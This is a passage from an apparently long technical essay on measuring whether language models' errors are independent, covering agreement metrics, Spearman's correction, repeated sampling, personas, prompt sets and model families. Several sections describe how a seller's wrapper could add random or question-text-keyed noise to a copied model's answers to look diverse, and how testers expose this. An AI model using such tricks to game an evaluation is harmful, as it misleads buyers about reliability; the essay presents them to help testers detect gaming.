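These figures are again calculated for illustration. The change is easy to make by dividing the model's internal scores by about 2.35 before turning them into probabilities. Raising the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model samples) divides the scores in the same way, but here the model still returns its top option.

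CAPA can also fall when no one is trying to game it. A model that assigns 97% probability to answers that are right 80% of the time is overconfident. If a developer corrected this in both copies by lowering 0.97 to 0.80 and splitting the remaining probability equally among the other answers, CAPA would fall from 0.84 to 0.35.

The remedy is to score only the chosen answers, as Goel and colleagues do when probabilities are unavailable. All three rows then score 1. But near-ties can again count as complete disagreements, and a model that gives an option 99% counts as identical to one that gives it 51%. That difference matters mainly if a system uses confidence, for example to decide when to pass a question to another model.

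Scoring chosen answers doesn't correct the noisy copy's score, which is still 0.65. To correct it, a tester needs to know how much of the difference between A and B comes from B's own answers varying from one run to the next.

### Correcting for self-agreement

The psychologist Charles Spearman dealt with this problem in 1904. If two measurements are noisy, the correlation between them will be weaker than the correlation between the things they measure. Spearman's correction, which Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, apply to numbers computed from AI models, divides by how well each measurement repeats:

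corrected correlation = correlation between A and B / √(A's self-correlation × B's self-correlation).

A model's self-correlation is the correlation between its right-or-wrong scores on two separate runs. Model A always repeats its answers, so its self-correlation is 1. Model B makes fresh random draws on each run, so its self-correlation is only 0.48. The square root of the product of these self-correlations, √(1 × 0.48), is about 0.69. Dividing the original correlation between A and B, also 0.69, by this number gives 1. Apart from the noise, the two models succeed and fail on the same questions.

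B's runs resemble A more than they resemble each other, which should make a buyer suspicious even without the formula. The buyer could also ask B every question five times and take the majority answer, which would be A's answer on more than 97% of questions.

Running a model several times does not by itself remove the noise. Tieman and Markou's pairings of repeated answers, for example, keep random variation in the measure. For A and B, the rate of identical wrong answers before adjusting for chance would be 53% instead of 100%, and more runs would only estimate the 53% more precisely. To remove the noise, the tester has to use the runs to measure self-agreement and then correct for it.

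The denominator in Spearman's formula is the highest possible agreement between two noisy measurements of the same thing. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares the internal structure of small models, uses it as a ceiling. In its example, two measurements that agree with their own repeats at 0.80 and 0.90 can't agree with each other beyond 0.85. The same idea roughly works for CAPA. The confident model above scores 0.84 with itself and the flattened one scores 0.21, so the ceiling is about 0.42. Their score with each other is 0.39, or 92% of the ceiling. It falls short of 100% because CAPA is not a correlation.

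Spearman's correction becomes unreliable when self-correlation is low, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Li and Ni tried it on two scores of how hard training images are to learn, using two training runs for each. In 70 of 100 image categories, the corrected correlation was greater than 1 in size, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. They also prove that if an estimated self-correlation can land arbitrarily close to zero, the correction's average squared error is infinite, even when the correlation and the self-correlations come from separate runs.

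Their alternative corrects only when both self-correlations pass a significance test, and then divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In a simulation with 500 items, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. The rule sometimes gives no corrected figure, which a buyer should not read as evidence of diversity, because a seller could cause it by adding enough noise. When half of A's answers are replaced, B's self-correlation falls to 0.16.

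The amount of randomness during testing also affects the result. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared how tool-using agents behave in different languages, dividing each agent's agreement across languages by its agreement with itself. When the temperature of one model, Gemma-3-27B, rose from 0 to 0.7, raw agreement stayed at about 0.66, but self-agreement fell from 0.91 to 0.76, which raised the corrected score from 0.73 to 0.84. Studies that report a corrected score therefore need to report the temperature too.

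Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee perfect self-agreement. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested ten commercially served models five times each, and the one set to zero agreed with itself no more often than the others.

### Noise fixed by the question's text

Spearman's correction relies on the noise changing between runs, and a seller can prevent that. Suppose B's program turns the text of each question into a number and uses it to decide whether to replace the answer, and with what. The replacements still look random across questions, but B now gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated. B's self-correlation is therefore 1, so the correction divides 0.69 by 1 and leaves it unchanged. Asking five times and taking the majority answer doesn't help either.

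Rewording the question exposes this, because a new wording produces a new number and so a new random draw, while A's answer should mostly stay the same. If B's results on the original and reworded questions correlate at 0.48, the correction again returns 1.

Li and Ni used rewording to solve the same problem, though not to game a metric. Their language models gave identical answers when they repeated a prompt, so reruns revealed no noise. They instead combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options and treated the 16 combinations as repeats. Changing the order also exposes the preference, mentioned earlier, for options in certain positions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that the accuracy of majority answers fell from 50% to 29% when the study *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shuffled the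 options.

Models that haven't been tampered with are also sensitive to wording, which makes the test harder to interpret. Li and Ni found that, for every model they tried, using a single prompt to measure how hard each question was for the model gave a reliability of at most 0.65. A self-correlation of 0.48 after rewording therefore doesn't prove tampering, and the tester needs to run untampered models through the same rewordings for comparison.

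The changes also have to be ones that shouldn't matter. Li and Ni treat changing the number of worked examples in a prompt as a different test, not a repeat of the same one. On a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging over such a change would hide a real difference in how the models behave.

A more careful seller could tie the noise to the question's meaning, for instance by having a model summarise the question and using the summary to choose the replacement. Rewording the question would then reveal little, but grading the answers would still expose the noise, because B rescues 1% of questions and damages 12% however the program picks its replacements.

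### Why repeated sampling can improve answers

Randomness can be useful. Developers often improve a model's accuracy by sampling it several times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no new training and no second model.

Such gains come from questions on which the model's answers vary. Suppose a model always answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to 10. On the other 20, each sample has a 60% chance of being right. One sample scores 82% on average. A vote over many samples scores 90%, because the right answer is the most common one on the 20 uncertain questions, but the vote still gets the 10 fixed errors wrong.

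Two samples from this model have an error correlation of 0.67, close to the 0.69 between A and B. But each sample is right where the other is wrong on 4.8% of questions, whereas B is right where A is wrong on 1% and wrong where A is right on 12%. When a model samples again, it reruns its reasoning and may correct a mistake, while B's program just guesses.

In both cases, voting over many runs removes the randomness and leaves the model's most likely answers. For B, these are A's answers, which score 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general form of this limit for yes-or-no decisions. As a committee with shared influences grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which a member is more likely to be wrong than right.

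Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of a model's agreement with itself on wrong answers comes from favouring particular answers to each question. They estimated these preferences from some runs, then used them to simulate independent votes. For five open models on two benchmarks, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement seen in other runs. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81–93% on graduate-level science and 59–78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people using different prompts, which may explain the shortfall.

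A model's most frequent answers can often be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on most of the science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

Models that reason at length before answering appear to repeat their mistakes even more. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each problem from two sizes of Qwen3, with the reasoning mode on and off, so each comparison used identical weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On multiple-choice questions, they matched 59–65% of the time without reasoning and 74–77% with it. Voting over eight samples still removed about a quarter of the errors a single sample made, with or without reasoning, across eight models on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with,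 so their accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, against 3.5 for the others.

### Repeated samples against different models

If one model's samples can improve its answers, a developer might not need a second model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued for mixing different models in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. In their method, several models each write a response, and another model combines the responses into one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, replaced the different models with repeated samples from the best one.

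On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares responses with GPT-4's own, combining six samples of WizardLM-2-8x22B gave a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for a mixture of six models and 53.1% for WizardLM alone. The mixture was at a disadvantage because the other five models had win rates of only 25% to 44% on their own. The benchmark also measures the judge's preferences, which are only loosely related to whether two models share errors.

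Li and colleagues found the same ordering on three benchmarks with right and wrong answers. Six samples from the best model for each benchmark beat all 13 mixtures they tried, though on general knowledge (MMLU) the margin over the best mixture was only 0.1 points. The comparison assumes the developer knows which model is best at each task. Sampling did not always improve on a single answer. In mathematics, combining six samples scored 68.4%, while the specialist model alone scored 69.6%. The model that combined the samples was weaker at mathematics than the specialist.

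More than 200 experiments with different combinations of models and temperatures separated the effect of quality from that of variety. Raising the average accuracy of the responses by one standard deviation added 2.6 to 4.7 points to the final result, depending on the benchmark. Raising their variety by the same amount added 1.4 to 2.8 points. Variety therefore helps if quality stays the same, and some of the variety in these experiments came only from a higher temperature. But developers usually increase variety by adding weaker models, which lowers average quality.

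Even when the models were similarly accurate, the results were mixed. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both score about 66% on MMLU. Combining three samples from each gave 70.7%, between the 69.0% from six Qwen samples and the 71.3% from six Llama samples. In another test, adding Llama after 30 Qwen samples raised accuracy by around 2 points, while adding a model 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

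Chen's results fit this account. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones. But mixing models beat repeated sampling in Chen's test of models with similar accuracy, described above. So Li and colleagues are right that repeated sampling is a strong competitor, but their main result depends heavily on how much worse the other models were.

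*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of shared errors. Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7. Li and Hai then estimated the correlation between the hidden scores behind the votes, which tends to be higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.

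Repeated samples of one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A majority vote of three samples gained almost nothing. Open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Li and Hai's formula for very large committees implies that if every member is right 80% of the time, the committee's error rate would fall from 20% to about 18% at a correlation of 0.84 and to about 14% at 0.6. The models gave one-word verdicts, which leaves less room for samples to vary than a long chain of reasoning would.

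Using different models does not reliably create independence, however. Li and Hai's roster included eight commercial models from eight companies. On items the models should have rejected, their average correlation was 0.78 for trick questions and 0.90 for factual claims, about as high as for repeated samples of a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

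*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers more encouraging evidence. It examined errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. These were no rarer in larger models, although other errors were. But Llama-3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. That is a strict test, since Llama may also have failed in other ways, and Llama is the larger model.

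A second model can also be useful when its answers don't count as votes. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) studied five models of similar size on ten long-answer tasks. When a model kept giving the same answer, the other models disagreed with it more if the answer was wrong. More samples from the first model could not have signaled the error, because they would have repeated it.

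## Do prompts, roles and changes of style create independence?

A wrapper can change how a model words its answers, which ideas or opinions it brings up, and which questions it gets wrong. Only a change in errors can make two versions of a model fail more independently. For example, telling a model to answer as a retired engineer might change every sentence of a reply about chemistry but leave the same wrong formula in it. A buyer who compared the two replies by eye or by compression distance would see a difference that doesn't affect reliability.

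Unlike the formatting programs discussed earlier, though, a prompt acts before the model starts to reason, so it can change the errors too.

### Personas change a model's ideas modestly

In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) measured how much a persona (a character the model is told to adopt) changes the ideas a model raises. They asked nine models to write ranked lists in response to 100 open-ended prompts, using five invented personas. They grouped list items with nearly the same meaning and scored each idea by how often it appeared and how high it ranked. From these scores, a simple classifier identified the right model 87.7% of the time but the right persona only 10.1% of the time.

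The 10.1% accuracy understates the effect of personas. It is below the 20% expected from guessing among five personas because the differences between models swamped those between personas. When Wigler and Tsfasman compared personas within a single model, the classifier was right 32.3% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from models echoing the persona's description, but it was still 28.4% after the strictest filter removed ideas close to the description.

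Giving the same persona to different models made their lists more alike on 82 of the 100 prompts. A company that gives several models the same elaborate persona may therefore lose some of the variety it is paying for, at least in the ideas the models raise.

Adding detail to a persona also quickly stops helping. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) put 100 questions on topics such as religion and gender politics to seven models. The personas came in four lengths, from a one-sentence occupation to a biography of about 150 words. Yao tested each length, and a version with no persona, in single answers, interviews and group discussions. Another model extracted the separate opinions from each response to reduce the effect of wording and format, and Yao measured how far apart the opinions were in meaning.

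Giving the model a one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain in diversity on most models. Adding a name, age, race and location reduced diversity on three of the seven. Then adding education, income and political leaning changed the average distance between opinions by only 0.004. Raising the temperature or asking for diverse perspectives did little, and the one-sentence occupation was 2.5 times as effective as the best of these alternatives.

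Neither study measured errors. Their questions have no answer key, and Yao's extraction step discards factual statements. Two personas that disagree about whether religion should shape the law could still make the same factual errors, such as giving the same wrong date for a treaty.

### Prompt sets for creative work

Prompts add variety most clearly in creative tasks. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, built sets of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A language model proposes new prompts, and the method rejects any that lower the quality of the responses too much. It then adds the remaining prompt whose responses differ most from those of the default prompt and the prompts already chosen. The model answers each new request using a prompt picked at random from the set.

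Across four tasks and three models, the responses' average diversity score from a judge model rose from 1.92 to 3.43 on a five-point scale, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. Novelty rose from 1.00 to 3.34. Novelty meant distance from the base model's own responses, so a low starting score was to be expected.

Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, did something similar with personas. They repeatedly rewrote a pool of personas to make them differ more in meaning, then had Gemma-4-31B suggest unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tin can. Responses were 78.8% more diverse than when the model was given only the task, and 98.5% were valid. The researchers chose the personas without reference to any task and used the same sets on all three of their benchmarks, so the gain did not come from tailoring the personas to the test.

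These are real gains for anyone who wants ideas, but they are poor evidence about errors. Someone asking for uses for a tin can has many good answers to choose from, and unusual suggestions are part of the goal. A factual question normally has one right answer. If a model's usual answer is right 80% of the time, a prompt that pushes it away from that answer will tend to lose more right answers than it gains.

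A quality threshold would limit the loss if quality meant accuracy on graded questions. Switching between two equally accurate prompts rescues as many questions as it damages, so if the model gets different questions right under each, some of those differences are real rescues. But Chen and colleagues measure distance by comparing word probabilities. Two prompts can be far apart on that measure because they lead to different subjects or styles, even if the model can answer the same factual questions under both.

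### How much prompts change a model's errors

Changing the prompt changes some individual answers. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four variations of the prompt. They found that a person turned down by one model was rarely turned down by all of them, though the models were similar to one another. Varying the prompt of a single model also produced "some diversity in predictions". Ganesh, in *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, uses the term "prompt multiplicity" for prompts that perform about equally well overall but give very different individual outputs. But a changed prediction may correct an error or introduce one, so neither finding shows how independent the failures are.

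Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, directly measured the correlation in correctness between a model's answers. They tested five models on 12 benchmarks, sampling each model repeatedly with one prompt and then with various prompt templates. The templates lowered the correlation in 55 of the 60 model-benchmark pairs, by an average of 16%.

That is evidence of decorrelation, but the effect is modest. Under the effective-number formula given earlier, any number of answers with a correlation of 0.60 is worth at most 1.7 independent ones. Cutting the correlation by 16%, to 0.50, raises that limit to 2.0.

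As earlier examples showed, added errors can also lower a correlation, and only a few are needed for a drop of this size. If a second prompt repeats all 20 errors that a first makes on 100 questions and adds five more, the correlation is 13% below a perfect 1. The average reduction of 16% should therefore be read alongside each template's accuracy.

*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) gives an example of this trade-off. The average error correlation was 0.39 in one group of personas and 0.46 in another. The less correlated group gained more from voting, but its members were individually less accurate, and its vote was slightly less accurate too, at 75.3% against 76.0%.

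### Strict and lenient roles

Developers often give one model several roles and have them debate. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) used three copies of GPT-5.5 to check whether a set of evidence supported a claim. A sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. The advocate's and the expert's errors were strongly correlated, at 0.67 to 0.93. The sceptic's and the advocate's errors were less correlated on two datasets, at 0.29 and 0.38.

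A sceptical prompt may not be as good as a second model, even though those last two figures are lower than many correlations between different models. A sceptic may differ from an advocate only in how much evidence it demands. In an invented example, two roles judge 100 claims, half of them supported, and the strict role accepts a claim only if the lenient role would accept it too.

| Role | Supported claims accepted (of 50) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 50) | Accuracy |
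|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 45 | 20 | 75% |
| Strict | 30 | 5 | 75% |

The two roles share 10 errors, since both reject five supported claims and both accept five unsupported ones. A rule that accepts a claim only when both roles accept it returns the strict role's verdicts, and a rule that accepts it when either does returns the lenient role's. Accuracy is 75% under both rules, even though the roles' error consistency is an excellent 0.20 and each is right on 15 of the other's 25 errors. If the developer added a third role of intermediate strictness and took a majority vote, the result would always match the third role's verdicts, so the developer could have used that role alone.

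The two roles do make different errors here, and a low joint error rate correctly reflects this. But a vote can't correct the errors that only one role makes, because when the two verdicts disagree, nothing in them shows which is right. Someone who cares much more about false acceptances than false rejections would gain from the strict role, but could get the same protection from a single strict prompt.

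Ji concludes that the panel mostly shifted its threshold in this way. On one dataset, the panel recognised 10.7 percentage points more unsupported claims than a single reference model, but 6.7 points fewer supported ones. The reference was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of debate. The second round of discussion also added little new meaning.

Rewriting the role prompts did not remove most of the errors. Ji used an automatic method to rewrite them and tested seven alternatives on 120 new claims. A revised prompt for the sceptic role raised accuracy by 5.8 points, and by 5.0 points when Ji repeated the test, but the first gain was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of alternatives. On 49 of the 120 claims, the panel was wrong with every set of prompts.

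### Checking proofs

The best evidence that prompts can do more than adjust strictness comes from mathematics. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, searched for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, find the errors in 140 flawed proofs of competition problems. A coding agent wrote and refined the prompts. One told the model to look for false lemmas, another to quote and check each passage, and another to try to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs.

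Twelve prompts together found the errors in 137 of the 140 proofs, while the strictest single prompt found them in 108. The model had to identify the same error as a separate annotation of the proof, so a prompt that rejected everything would not have scored well. The result still looks better than it is, because the agent had searched for prompts that worked on these same 140 proofs and because individual prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

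Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for a set that would also accept good proofs. The final version asks for 12 verdicts, using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the verdicts are favourable. On one benchmark it raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, although the researchers had tuned the prompts on a different model. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on correct and on flawed proofs.)

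The set of prompts reduced both missed errors and false alarms, whereas a change in strictness alone would reduce one and increase the other. It also beat a single prompt repeated 12 times, so the gain did not come only from averaging out random variation.

A plausible explanation is that checking a proof is partly a search for an error that is already in the text, so a prompt about lemmas can direct the model to a line it had missed. When a question depends on a fact the model never learned, no prompt can supply it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ji's agents also had the relevant evidence. But Ji tried fewer prompts and counted only the final verdicts of a panel with a fixed voting rule, so a correct verdict from one role could have been missing from the results.

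### Different names, similar errors

If changing the prompt often leaves errors in place, the obvious alternative is to use a model from another company. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, every model read the same passages and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information.

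Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which come from different families, had the most similar errors of any pair of models, with an error consistency of 0.78. They gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. The two sizes of Qwen, 9B and 27B, had an error consistency of 0.52. For comparison, Qwen 9B scored 0.83 against a vote of five of its own readings with the passages in different orders.

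The lowest error consistency, 0.28, was between Qwen 9B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which is from a third family. Most of Nemotron's apparent independence came from its lower accuracy, so the score is weak evidence for mixing families. Nemotron was right on only 33% of claims and Qwen 9B on 62%, which limits their error consistency to about 0.46. Divided by that maximum, the score is 0.60, close to the 0.65 for the two Qwen models.

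The models' errors depended heavily on how readily they gave a verdict. Qwen 27B answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for Qwen 9B. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while Qwen 27B and Gemma answered that the evidence was insufficient. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the two larger models were following it more literally. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed that prompt using the 9B model and did not try another prompt, so it is unclear how much of the similarity between Qwen 27B and Gemma came from the shared instructions.

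The study also tested whether a panel of roles could correct a single judge. Two roles proposed quotations for or against the claim, and an auditor decided what each quotation showed without being told what it was meant to prove. If the admitted quotations were enough to decide the claim, a program replaced the judge's verdict with its own. Otherwise the judge's verdict stood. For each of the six arrangements, the table shows the error consistency between the panel and the judge it corrected.

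| Models proposing quotations | Auditor | Judge | Error consistency | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 0.65 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 0.56 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma | Qwen 27B | 0.54 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 27B and Nemotron | Gemma | Qwen 27B | 0.49 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 0.34 | 10.0 |

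The panel with the least overlap produced the largest gain, and the panel with the most overlap produced the smallest. But there were only six arrangements, involving just two judges. Both small gains were for Qwen 9B, which was the more accurate judge and so had fewer errors to correct. Among the four panels that corrected Qwen 27B, the gain hardly varied between scores of 0.43 and 0.54. The best combination reached 186 correct verdicts, the same number as Qwen 9B alone.

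Changing the auditor's model family did not help. When Gemma replaced Qwen 27B as auditor, error consistency with the judge rose from 0.43 to 0.54, although the confidence intervals overlap. Dividing the work into roles did not create much independence either. In an earlier test by the same researchers, a single model filled every role, and all 22 of the panel's wrong verdicts were on claims the judge also got wrong.

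Other studies have found similar overlap between companies' models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, and that rewording the prompt for all of them barely changed this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasting exaggerates the overlap somewhat, because an event that nobody could have foreseen produces an error in every forecast. But human forecasters face the same problem, and the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between them.

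Model names do give some information about shared errors. Kim and colleagues found more identical errors between models with the same developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from one Qwen model, changing only the random seed. Their errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same group. But family membership did not consistently predict lower correlations. A buyer with no test results should still prefer a model from another developer, but measuring how much two models' errors overlap on a few hundred graded questions would be far more informative.

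### Varied prompts against varied models

The most useful experiment would compare one model under several prompts against several models under one prompt, with every version equally accurate. Two studies come close to this design.

In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), one model wrote three interpretations of a yes-or-no question and answered each, and the majority answer was used. This was often more accurate than a vote of three different models that all answered a single interpretation. Higher accuracy does not establish that the errors were more independent, because several answers from a strong model can beat a mixture that includes weaker models even if the strong model's errors overlap more, as in Li and colleagues' work on repeated sampling.

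*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) controlled for accuracy but did not vary the prompt. On average, errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. When the number and accuracy of voters were equal, different models outscored repeated answers from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. That is only about four or five of its 30 problems, and the advantage almost disappeared on the 2025 competition and on graduate-level science questions.

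Combining these figures with those of Yu and colleagues gives a rough estimate. If varied prompts lowered Liu's correlation of 0.68 by 16%, it would be 0.57, about halfway to the 0.47 for different families. The next table converts the three correlations into joint error rates for pairs of voters that are each 80% accurate. The middle row is a guess because it combines results from different models and benchmarks.

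| Pair of answers | Correlation of errors | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 0.68 | 14.9% |
| Same model, different prompts | 0.57 | 13.1% |
| Models from different families | 0.47 | 11.5% |
| Independent | 0 | 4.0% |

On these numbers, neither varied prompts nor a second model would come close to providing independence. A second model would be somewhat better, but varied prompts would be worth using when one is unavailable.

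A proper test needs four groups, each giving the same number of answers per question:

- one model with the same prompt every time;
- one model with a different prompt each time;
- different models with the same prompt;
- different models, each with its own prompt.

The first group shows how much variation comes from sampling alone. The last group is included because a shared prompt can cause shared errors, as it may have for Qwen 27B and Gemma.

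The tester should match models and prompts for accuracy on one set of questions and compare their errors on another, so that lucky scores on the first set do not distort the comparison. For yes-or-no judgements, the tester should also report false acceptances and false rejections separately, so that readers can see when only strictness has changed.

The test would need about 3,000 questions to distinguish a joint error rate of 13.1% from one of 11.5%, assuming that on a tenth of the questions one pair fails together and the other does not. It would also need to cover several kinds of task, because a set of prompts that works well for finding a gap in a proof may not help with a question about an obscure date.

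## Does disagreement on easy questions or between wrong answers count?

A second model can disagree with the first on questions the first gets right, or on questions both get wrong. Most similarity metrics count at least one of these kinds of disagreement as diversity, although neither corrects an error.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 200 of them hard, and model A fails exactly those 200. Wrapper B repeats all of A's failures and adds 100 errors on easy questions. C, a different model, fails 150 of the hard questions and 50 of the easy ones.

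| | Wrapper B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions failed (of 200) | 200 | 150 |
| Easy questions failed (of 800) | 100 | 50 |
| Disagreement rate with A | 10% | 10% |
| Error consistency with A | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Joint error rate with A | 20% | 15% |
| Rescued questions | 0 | 50 |
| Damaged questions | 100 | 50 |

B and C have identical disagreement rates and similar error consistencies, but B corrects none of A's errors, while C corrects a quarter of them. If B made 24 more errors on easy questions, its error consistency would drop below C's, and B would look more independent than C.

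All of B's extra errors are on questions A gets right, so under the ceiling Chen derives, they don't increase how much a router or vote could improve on A.

### Reporting results by difficulty

One remedy is to report easy and hard questions separately, as in the first two rows of the table. The tester should give failure counts for each group, because error consistency is uninformative when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Here, C's error consistency with A would be 0 in both groups.

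The tester also has to decide which questions are hard. In the example, the hard questions are the ones A fails, which would be a poor method in practice. If A and B together set the difficulty, the 100 questions that B fails on purpose would move into a middle group, and B would no longer appear to be failing easy questions. Using other models to set the difficulty avoids this problem, provided they are not closely related to A or B and, as Jo and colleagues' results suggest, are varied.

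A simpler measure, which needs no difficulty ratings, is the second model's failure rate on the questions the first model fails. With A as the first model, this rate is 100% for B and 75% for C. If their failures were independent of A's, these rates would match their overall failure rates of 30% and 20%. Adding errors on easy questions can't lower the rate, because it only covers questions that A got wrong.

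The direction of the calculation matters, however. A fails 67% of the questions that B fails and 75% of those that C fails, so a seller who reversed it could make B look better than C. Focal diversity, one of the measures in Kim's audit, averages over both directions. Its value is 0 for an exact copy of A and 0.10 for B, even though neither corrects any of A's errors.

The figure is also reliable only if A fails on enough questions. With 200 failures, a measured rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If A were right on 95% of the questions, it would have only 50 failures, and the margin would be about 12 points. If A's answers vary between runs, the tester should also report how often a second run of A fails on the same questions, since some apparent rescues may be luck.

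### What is known about difficulty

Shared errors on easy questions can greatly affect a vote. To test this, Kim randomly split the audit's 30 models in half, used one half's accuracy to sort the questions into three difficulty bands, and formed groups of three models from the other half. The table shows the correlation between a group's joint error rate and its gain from voting, after controlling for accuracy, in two random splits.

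| Difficulty | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.851 | −0.747 |
| Medium | −0.855 | −0.790 |
| Hard | −0.219 | −0.182 |

The medium band had only 36 questions in one split and 42 in the other, so its figures are the least certain. The contrast between easy and hard questions is clearer. It likely arises because most members are right on easy questions, so the vote fails mainly when two of them get the same question wrong.

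This doesn't make B's extra errors useful. If A and B voted with a third model that was right on every question, A and the third model would outvote B on the 100 easy questions that B fails. But if B repeated A's wrong answers, A and B would outvote the third model on all 200 hard questions.

The weak correlation on hard questions doesn't show that shared failures there are harmless either. Kim notes that the gain from voting varied little on those questions, which can by itself make a correlation weak.

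The audit's main results also come from a fairly easy set of questions. Kim began with 500 questions and kept the 356 for which a program could read an answer from every model. The models averaged 79.1% on the kept questions and 65.9% on the dropped ones, where they also disagreed more. Of the dropped questions, 63.2% belonged in the hard band.

Kim argues that the filter mostly removed questions on which joint error is less informative about voting anyway. But those may be the questions for which people most want a second model. When Kim kept 451 questions by using only 16 models, the overall correlation weakened from −0.43 to −0.24, though changing the models may explain part of that.

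Goel and colleagues used a different method to find that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. They ranked questions by the share of models that answered correctly, sorted them into bands and calculated the average CAPA in each.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because question difficulty was measured using the same models that were being compared. If the same share of models fails every question in a difficulty band, their excess agreement in being right or wrong must average close to zero across all pairs, however dependent the models are. Goel and colleagues averaged only some of the pairs, and CAPA also counts matching wrong answers, so the effect on their figures is unclear. Measuring difficulty with separate models, as Kim did, would avoid the problem.

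Even if two models are equally similar on easy and hard questions, they fail together more often on the hard ones. Suppose two equally accurate models have an error consistency of 0.2 on both kinds of question. If each is right on 95% of the easy questions, they fail together on 1.2% of them. If each is right on 40% of the hard questions, they fail together on 40.8%.

Some of the hardest questions have faulty answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models failed. On seven questions in the benchmark, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option, and in six of those cases the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Most of the questions that every model failed had a valid key, but a faulty key can turn a shared right answer into a joint failure, or credit a second model with correcting the first when it has made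 a mistake. Testers should check the key wherever nearly all models choose the same answer and the key marks it wrong.

### Different wrong answers to the same question

Engineers who build redundant software distinguish programs that fail on different inputs from programs that fail differently on the same input. A wrapper can easily manufacture the second kind of difference in a language model by returning the model's second choice whenever its top two options are nearly tied.

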